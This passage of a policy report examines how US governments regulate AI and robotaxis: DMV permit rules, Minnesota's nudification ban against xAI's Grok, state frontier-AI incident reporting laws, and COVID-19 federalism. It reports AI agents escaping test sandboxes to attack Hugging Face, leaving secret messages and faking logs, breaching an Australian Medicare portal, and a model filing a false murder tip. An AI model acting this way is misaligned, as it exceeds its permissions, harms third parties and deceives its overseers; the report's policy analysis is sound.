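On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict a company without shutting it down, by cutting the size of its fleet, shrinking the area or hours in which it runs, or requiring a person in the car. These are close to the limits San Francisco asked for in 2023, though the DMV decides when to use them. Companies must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it. Until then, the DMV had heard about such cases only from social media and the news.

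Cities have gained some powers in emergencies. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a 2024 state law and the new rules let local emergency officials send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, had shown why this was necessary. Cars belonging to Waymo, Cruise's former rival, made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally and demanded that the cars leave the streets.

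Police have gained less authority. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California Assembly Transportation Committee found that the rules set no penalty and do not require police to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore depends on the company to report itself, much as it did in October 2023.

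### The federal push to replace state rules

The federal government has been loosening design rules for driverless cars while starting to regulate how they drive. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July it was working on safety requirements for how the cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The same month the Transportation Department addressed San Francisco's old complaint, telling developers that a driverless car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

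New federal safety standards could weaken state rules even if Congress does nothing. Under the federal vehicle safety law, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard on that aspect must be identical to it. States have been able to regulate driverless cars largely because no federal standard covers how they should drive. If NHTSA issues one, companies may well argue that it overrides the conditions in California's permits, and the courts would have to decide whether suspending a permit counts as setting a standard.

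Congress could do the same thing more directly. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards and preempt state laws on driverless cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it on February 10, 2026, by 12 votes to 11. Its Democratic cosponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted no, although she still expected a deal between the parties, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). A national framework for driverless trucks has advanced more easily. On May 22 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a larger bill that includes one, according to the Office of Congressman Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). As of June, it was unclear whether either chamber would agree on a law for driverless vehicles generally, according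 to Holland & Knight (2026).

Supporters of a single national rule, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), want to avoid regulations that vary by state. That is reasonable for design standards, because a carmaker cannot easily build a different car for each state. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called some of the proposals before the subcommittee "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local protections.

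A national design standard could coexist with a state's power to suspend a fleet. But if Congress ended state permits without giving NHTSA an equivalent power, no agency could suspend a fleet as the DMV did in 2023. Under such a law, Cruise's cars would have kept running until the company chose to stop them, or until NHTSA finished its investigation or went to court.

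## Can one state ban an AI product that is sold everywhere?

California could stop Cruise by suspending its permits, but an image generator doesn't need a permit. When people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexual images, state officials had to rely on general laws or write new ones. Minnesota passed the country's first law banning the tools that make such images.

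### What Grok did, and who responded

xAI released its image generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025 with a "Spicy Mode" for paying subscribers. Late that December Musk announced that Grok could edit any picture on X, the social network that carries it, with a single click, according to Recording Law's *Teens Sue xAI Over Grok's Sexually Explicit Deepfake Images*. Users could now take a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

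After an outcry in several countries, xAI said in January that it had stopped all users from editing pictures of "real people in revealing clothing," according to Geo News' *Tennessee minors sue Musk's xAI, alleging Grok generated explicit images of them*. The company also promised to block such edits in places where they were illegal, Fortune (2026) reported. Engadget reported in *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* that users could still use Grok to undress people in pictures after these announcements.

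California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and House Democrats and the European Union also announced inquiries. In March Baltimore sued xAI, apparently the first city to do so, according to the NBC News report *Baltimore sues Musk's xAI over Grok's creation of sexually explicit images*. The week before, three Tennessee plaintiffs, two of them minors, had filed a proposed class action in California. Two Arkansas families sued in July. Lawsuits like these are slow and mostly concern images that already exist, but they can be expensive. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

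Federal authorities have mainly pursued the people who make or share AI-generated sexual images. The Justice Department prosecuted a Minnesota school district employee who photographed children in his care and used AI to turn the pictures into abuse images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Because the act targets publication, someone who makes a fake nude of an adult coworker but doesn't share it does not break the act, and neither does the company whose tool made the image.

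### What Minnesota banned

The Minnesota campaign began with a case that had little to do with Grok. In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise of Minneapolis learned that a friend of 20 years had used a family photo from her private Facebook page to make pornographic images of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Guistolise and two other victims testified at the first hearing on House File 1606 on February 19, 2026. The House passed the bill on April 23 with one vote against, the Senate passed it unanimously on April 29, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7. It took effect on August 1.

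The law applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids them to let a user "nudify" an image or video, or to do it on the user's behalf. Two conditions define nudifying:

- The altered or generated picture shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show.
- The result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part is theirs.

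Advertising such a service is also illegal. The ban exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, so a person can still do the same thing by hand in photo-editing software.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages, and can ask a court to order the company to stop. The attorney general does not have to show that the company intended or knew about a particular image, so a provider that prohibits nudification and tries to prevent it can still be liable when a user gets around its filters. TechSpot reports that in xAI's worst case, 100,000 such images would cost a company $50 billion.

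The ban was meant to contain the harm through those penalties, which give a company a strong reason to act without waiting for an order. But the ban was much slower than a permit suspension. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision, while Minnesota's ban took effect seven months after Grok's one-click editing began, even though the legislature had moved fairly quickly.

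### The free speech case against the ban

xAI sued Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state may forbid people to distribute fake nudes without consent, but argued that this law covers far more than that and violates the First Amendment. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes some of the company's examples: shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a picture of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objected that the law makes no exception for people who consent to an image of themselves.

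Minnesota replied that it was regulating a product, not speech. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the attorney general's office pointed out that xAI itself calls Grok Imagine a tool and says that users create the images. The office argued that parody is safe because the law covers only pictures realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and that adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one. It compared relying on existing laws against sharing such images to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak.

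xAI's complaint about breadth has some force. The state's own brief accepts that the ban would cover a realistic AI picture of a fully dressed man changed to show him in a Speedo, which many people would not call pornography. But xAI was asking the court to strike down the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win that kind of First Amendment case, a challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. xAI offered examples of harmless images and no figures for how common they are. It did have figures for the other side. It told the court that in 2026 it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation.

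xAI based its case entirely on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws. It did not argue that Minnesota was interfering with interstate commerce. That argument had already worked against another Minnesota law in the same appeals court. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit kept a limit on generic drug price increases on hold because it probably violated the Dormant Commerce Clause, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025) reported. The argument may be weaker for Grok, since xAI can change the product for Minnesotans without changing it for anyone else. Either way, the case will not settle whether one state's AI rule can burden the national market too much.

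On August 18, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a case between other parties. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It did not ask the judge to block the law. The department had gone further in April, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law as a party. The August filing against Minnesota's restriction came two months after federal officials had themselves forced Anthropic's models offline.

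### What the judge decided, and what he did not

xAI asked the court to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against it while the lawsuit went on. Judge Donovan Frank refused twice, on July 31 and September 4. Neither ruling said whether the law is constitutional.

Courts in that part of the country weigh four things before they grant a preliminary injunction: whether the party asking for it is likely to win, whether that party faces harm that money cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest. A court can deny the injunction solely because the party has not shown such harm, even in a free speech case. Frank decided the September motion on the last three factors and did not discuss xAI's chances of winning.

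Frank's main reason was xAI's delay in suing. It had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, and he concluded that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. xAI had warned of enormous penalties, lost customers and the cost of changing Grok, but it had not shown that such losses were likely soon. By September it had changed Grok for Minnesota users, which made its claim of an emergency harder to believe. Frank also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State." xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images.

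Frank called the constitutional questions complex and said they would get full consideration. He still had to rule on the state's motion to dismiss, in which Ellison argued that the law is constitutional and that xAI has no right to sue on behalf of its users. He also left open a permanent injunction. Other states could therefore conclude from the September ruling that a company that waits too long to challenge a law like this one may be subject to it for a while, but not that they could safely copy the law.

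### The appeals court's one-sentence order

xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold for the duration of the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*.

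The judges may have thought that the law probably violates the First Amendment, or only that Frank made too much of the delay. In February the same court refused to block another Minnesota law, a ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections, because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI had waited less than three months. Courts normally consider a party's chances of winning before they grant this kind of order, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota, though not a strong one because the judges did not explain it.

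It is also unclear whether the appeals court's order paused the whole law. News reports said it did, but xAI had asked the trial court to bar enforcement only against itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of July 31. If the appeals court granted no more than that, Minnesota can still enforce the law against other nudification services. As of the first week of December 2026, there was no report of a decision on the appeal, and the hold appeared to still be in place.

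### Did the ban change Grok?

Minnesota's nudification law changed Grok in that state. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions that apply only there. xAI also reported that moderation of image-editing requests from the state had risen by more than 10%. There is no sign that the law led xAI to make the same changes elsewhere. The nationwide restrictions dated from January, before the bill's first hearing, and followed pressure from many governments at once.

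The 10% figure comes from a company that wanted to show the court how burdensome the law was, and it does not show what the additional blocked requests were for. Some may have been for the kind of swimwear picture xAI says the First Amendment protects. There is a little independent evidence that the filters worked. The Minneapolis television station FOX 9 reports in *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that in August Grok refused to nudify a photo the station had used in an earlier demonstration. The station tested only that photo, and the test does not show whether Grok would have accepted the request from a user in Wisconsin.

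xAI's response helps to answer a question that the Anthropic shutdown left open. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, but xAI could sort its users by location well enough to say that it was complying with Minnesota's law, even with $500,000 at stake for each violation. State rules on hosted models therefore need not become national rules by accident. This is good news for a company worried about having to obey the strictest state everywhere, and for people in other states who want to keep using a product that Minnesota dislikes. It is bad news for anyone hoping that one determined state can protect the whole country.

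Location blocks may not fully protect Minnesotans either. A man in Iowa could upload a picture of a woman in Saint Paul, and a filter based on the user's location would not stop him. The law lets a victim who lives in Minnesota sue in a Minnesota court, but it does not specify whether the ban covers an image made in another state. If a court decided that it does, blocking Minnesota users would not be enough for xAI to comply. The company would have to recognize pictures of Minnesotans, which is impractical, or turn off the feature nationwide. The interstate commerce objection that xAI left out of its lawsuit would then become much more serious.

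The ban also did little to stop smaller services, at least at first. FOX 9 found that other easy-to-find sites still produced fake nude photos and a video from the same picture after August 1, though Ellison said the state was enforcing the law. xAI has American offices, money and a reputation to protect, so it has reason to take a large penalty seriously. An anonymous website run from abroad has much less to lose, and Minnesota has no obvious way to collect a penalty from it. One man using an obscure app could still make fake nude images of dozens of women, the kind of abuse that prompted the bill.

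Even so, two months of restrictions on one of the most widely used image generators probably protected some people in Minnesota. Any such benefit depended on a law that xAI may no longer have to obey. News reports on the October order do not mention whether the company has lifted its Minnesota restrictions. It could lift them from its own servers without telling the state.

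## Who is told when an AI system causes a dangerous incident?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report only the most serious incidents. Minnesota's nudification law does not require companies to report what their systems do. The reporting laws are meant to let officials hear about a danger from the company that knows most about it, but in June 2026 the federal government heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive.

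### Three laws on one template

California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws therefore differ mainly in their reporting deadlines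 and in who receives the reports.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with most duties starting by 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
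| Power to order a model stopped | None | None | None |

From 2027, a company may have to report a serious incident to an emergency manager in Sacramento, a financial regulator in New York and two offices in Illinois. It will probably follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the Illinois deadlines. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives the 2028 date.

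California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no fine if they don't. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report a developer sends, but the act does not let it require the company to answer questions. New York's office can write regulations as well as receive reports, which may let it ask for more information. But an official in any of the three states who found something alarming in a report would have to take it to someone with the power to act, such as an attorney general who could sue.

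### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers do not have to report everything that goes wrong. California's act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The act reserves that term for the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
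- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Except in cases of deception, California requires developers to report an incident only after it has caused harm. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt, and by then the copies might have spread widely. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life has the same gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

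The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The reporting requirement left out even large incidents such as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on the company's servers, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

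Of the incidents California's AI law requires developers to report, deception was the closest fit for OpenAI's breach. The research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. So OpenAI arguably should have reported the breach, provided the deception also revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. However, developers are likely to follow the state's reading until a court rejects it.

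A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A threshold is reasonable, because an office that received hundreds of trivial reports might overlook the important one. But a breakout that injures nobody is a warning that gives officials time to act before the next one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

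OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The report treats the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. On that view, a threshold that excluded the first big case is a serious defect.

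### Philadelphia and Canberra

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the killings, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

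The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police still called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic said in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

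None of the three state laws would have required a report, because the false tip injured nobody and the model misled the police rather than its developer. Haiku 4.5 may also be too small to count as a frontier model. Pennsylvania has no such law.

The Australian case was more serious. On June 18 an OpenAI agent found a way to make a government server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without an account or a password. It got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, sets out what happened next:

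| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old test records |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email |
| September 15 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
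| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

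A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. About eight of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of the next four weeks. It would not have shortened the week and a half that Australian officials took, after the email arrived, to tell their own cybersecurity agency and contact the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence of delays and worries in Canberra in the government's own emails and texts.

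The state laws each name an agency to receive incident reports. California also has a secure portal where members of the public can report incidents, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A police department that suspected an AI system of sending it false tips could report it there, though Cal OES may choose whether to review reports from the public.

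### Who hears about it after Sacramento

California's act covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier model, even one outside California. Suppose an agent escapes from a San Francisco company's test, breaks into a Cleveland hospital's computers and turns off the patient monitors, and a patient is hurt. The company would have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the danger to life were continuing, it would also have to alert a suitable authority, such as the Cleveland police, within 24 hours. If the danger had passed, California's law would not require it to tell anyone else.

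The office could then send the report to California's legislature or governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies," which most naturally means California's own, but it does not have to send it to anyone. Before sharing it, the office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The act has no procedure for telling Ohio or Cleveland, and neither California nor the company has to tell the hospital.

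The hospital would probably notice that something was wrong, but it might not know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face detected and shut down the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Until a victim knows the source, it cannot call the company that can switch the agent off. It can only defend its own computers, while the agent may be attacking others. Data breach laws do not solve this, because they generally require notice from the organization that lost the data, not from the developer of the software that took it.

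The federal government is slightly better placed than Cleveland to learn of an incident. California may forward reports to federal agencies, and companies often contact them voluntarily, as OpenAI says it did after the Hugging Face breach. But no federal law requires companies to report incidents, so members of Congress who want details have to write to the companies. Some members asked Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and were dissatisfied with the answers, according to a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar.

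That letter also contains a good argument for telling more people. Anthropic says the earliest of its incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The timing suggests that OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to look for the same problem. A confidential report to an emergency office in Sacramento would not have prompted that review.

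California exempts incident reports from its public records law because publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response. A detailed account of how an agent broke out of its test environment, for example, could help someone repeat it. That is a reason to keep reports off the internet, but a weak reason to keep them from emergency officials in other states, who handle confidential information all the time. As things stand, those officials and the public will have to rely mainly on a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, a year after the law took effect.

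### Federal reports instead of state ones, and no local ones

California may receive fewer incident reports if the federal government sets up its own reporting system. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that chooses the federal route and follows the federal rule then counts as complying with California's reporting requirement. If it breaks the federal rule, California can treat that as a violation of state law. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

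If California accepted a federal reporting rule in place of its own, companies would not have to file the same report several times during an emergency. But SB 53 lets the state accept a federal rule that does not require any report to California. The state would then depend on federal officials to pass on what they heard, and SB 53 has no mechanism to make them do it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can withdraw its approval only if the federal rule stops meeting the act's conditions, and sharing reports with California is not one of them.

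Cities have less room to make up for these gaps. SB 53 cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further and reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These limits are sensible in that a company with a runaway agent should not have to look up the reporting rules of every town in California. But legislators did not give cities a right to be notified by the state. A California city could probably still require incident reports in its own software contracts, but those would not cover an agent from a company it has never dealt with, like the one that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

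## How did federal, state and local governments clash over COVID-19?

California and Illinois limited their cities' authority before any AI emergency occurred. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments were still arguing over how much authority cities should have, among other questions. States had the main responsibility for public health, but Berman (2020), in *The Roles of the State and Federal Governments in a Pandemic*, explains that federal laws and the federal government's own plans also called for a national response to an outbreak that large. The conflicts took four forms: the federal government left states to compete for supplies, it issued orders that the courts blocked, states shut out one another's residents, and states overruled their own cities.

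### Bidding for ventilators

President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020. Days later, he told governors in a conference call to find their own medical supplies, according to *The strength of a weak centre*, a comparison of pandemic politics in the United States and the European Union. In a letter to Senator Charles Schumer, Trump called the federal government "merely a back-up for state governments."

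*States Divided* (Kettl, 2020) describes how states then bid against each other and against federal buyers for ventilators and protective equipment such as masks. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, complained that the bidding had pushed the price of a ventilator from $25,000 to $40,000. Some states also waited to see how much the federal government would reimburse before they started buying, according to a Florida emergency management leader interviewed for *Preparing for the next pandemic* (Liu, Waldman and colleagues, 2024).

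The Federal Emergency Management Agency took charge of the response on March 19 and began sending supplies late that month, but it distributed them unevenly, according to *United States response to the COVID-19 pandemic, January–November 2020*. The administration used the Defense Production Act a few times, but not widely or long enough to end the shortages.

The governors had no legal way to get more, because the emergency statutes let the president act but leave the decision to the president. States can cooperate without federal help, and in May 2020 New York and six other northeastern states agreed to buy equipment together. The agreement could stop the seven from bidding against each other, but they would still have to compete with other buyers.

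### Federal orders that the courts blocked

In other cases the federal government did more than Congress had authorized. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with federal assistance or federally backed loans. After that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, imposed its own nationwide ban in September. It reasoned that people who lost their homes would crowd in with others and spread the virus. The agency relied on a 1944 law that lets it use measures such as fumigation and pest extermination to stop disease from spreading between states.

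The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Blocks Enforcement of the CDC's Eviction Moratorium* called the CDC's eviction moratorium unprecedented in its breadth and its reach into state and local law. On August 26, 2021, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let a lower court's ruling against the moratorium take effect (SCOTUSblog, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*). Its two main reasons were that it expects Congress to speak clearly when giving an agency powers of vast economic and political significance, and that state law mainly governs the landlord-tenant relationship (U.S. Supreme Court, 2021).

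The workplace vaccine rule failed for a similar reason. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told employers with at least 100 workers to have their staff vaccinated or else tested weekly and masked. The rule would have affected more than 84 million people, according to a case summary on JD Supra. On January 13, 2022, the Court put it on hold in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022). The majority reasoned that OSHA's statute covers dangers at work, and people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. Reason's *In the Case That Blocked OSHA's Vaccine Mandate, the Justices Disagreed* quotes the majority's concession that OSHA could regulate laboratories that study the virus, or especially crowded workplaces. The same day, the Court let the federal government require vaccination for staff at health facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money,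 because Congress had let the health secretary attach safety conditions to those funds.

An AI company that received a letter like the one Anthropic got in June 2026 could cite the eviction and workplace rulings to argue that Congress never clearly authorized the Commerce Department to switch off a chatbot. The government could reply that an order to one company is a much smaller step than a rule for 84 million workers, and that courts usually defer more to the executive branch on national security.

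On April 13, 2020, President Trump said he had total authority over reopening the economy. He dropped the claim within days and left the decision to the governors. Legal Planet's *In Support of Public Health Federalism* (2020), a post on an environmental law blog, explains that his claim would have failed because neither a president nor a court can override state and local health authority unless Congress has acted. Congress could have used its power over interstate commerce to impose a national policy on almost any part of the crisis, but it mostly chose not to.

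Federal officials also tried to stop states from doing more. Clayton and Evans argued in *Federal COVID-19 Response Unlawfully Blocks State Public Health Efforts* that the administration was claiming emergency powers it did not have in order to block state measures that protected vulnerable people.

### Checkpoints between states

In late March 2020, when New York had the country's worst outbreak, Rhode Island's state police began stopping cars with New York license plates and telling the people inside to quarantine for 14 days. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, threatened to sue. Within days Rhode Island's governor, Gina Raimondo, extended the quarantine to visitors from every other state. By June the outbreak had moved south and west, and New York, New Jersey and Connecticut announced a 14-day quarantine for people arriving from states with high infection rates. The first list included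 Florida, which in March had ordered travelers from the New York area to isolate.

States could quarantine travelers because they hold most quarantine powers, as the COVID-19 Policy Playbook's *Federalism in Pandemic Prevention and Response* (2020) explains. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld Louisiana's quarantine inspections of ships and treated such laws as valid until Congress displaces them. But the Constitution also protects travel between states and limits discrimination against outsiders. Rhode Island's first order was vulnerable because it singled out the residents of one state. New York's quarantine was easier to defend because it depended on infection rates and also covered New Yorkers coming home. Similarly, under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a state's ban on an AI model would be easier to defend if it depended on the model's risks and also applied to in-state developers.

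### States overruling their cities

Cities and counties were often the first to act. Several counties around San Francisco Bay jointly issued the country's first stay-at-home order, according to *Pandemic Preemption*, a law review article by Gartner. Governors then began to take control. The Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health law institute at Harvard, reported that 18 states had explicitly preempted local social distancing rules by July 1, 2020. Some governors' orders set a floor, which let cities adopt stricter rules, while at least eight of the statewide stay-at-home orders set only a ceiling, which barred stricter rules. Other states barred cities from making rules on a subject and made none themselves.

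Georgia overrode local COVID-19 rules more than once. In April 2020 a statewide order overturned beach closures in the small coastal city of Tybee Island, according to New America's *COVID-19 Hits Local Democracy Where It Hurts*. In July Governor Brian Kemp barred cities from requiring masks and sued Atlanta's mayor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, to stop the city from enforcing its mask rule. The Georgia Municipal Association, which represents the state's cities, argued that the state constitution did not let a governor use legislative powers in this way, even in an emergency. Kemp dropped the suit in August and then allowed local mask rules under certain conditions, so no court decided who was right.

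Florida Governor Ron DeSantis at first let cities and counties set their own COVID-19 rules. But in September 2020 he stopped them from collecting fines from people who broke mask rules, and in May 2021 he suspended local COVID-19 policies and prohibited new ones.

The cities were in a weak legal position because they are creations of their state. Most states with home rule, which gives cities general authority over local affairs, count health and safety as a local matter, but governors argued that their emergency powers overrode home rule. McDonald, Goodman and Hatch (2020) warned in *Tensions in State–Local Intergovernmental Response to Emergencies* that limits that do not fit local needs are a nuisance in normal times but "potentially catastrophic in emergencies."

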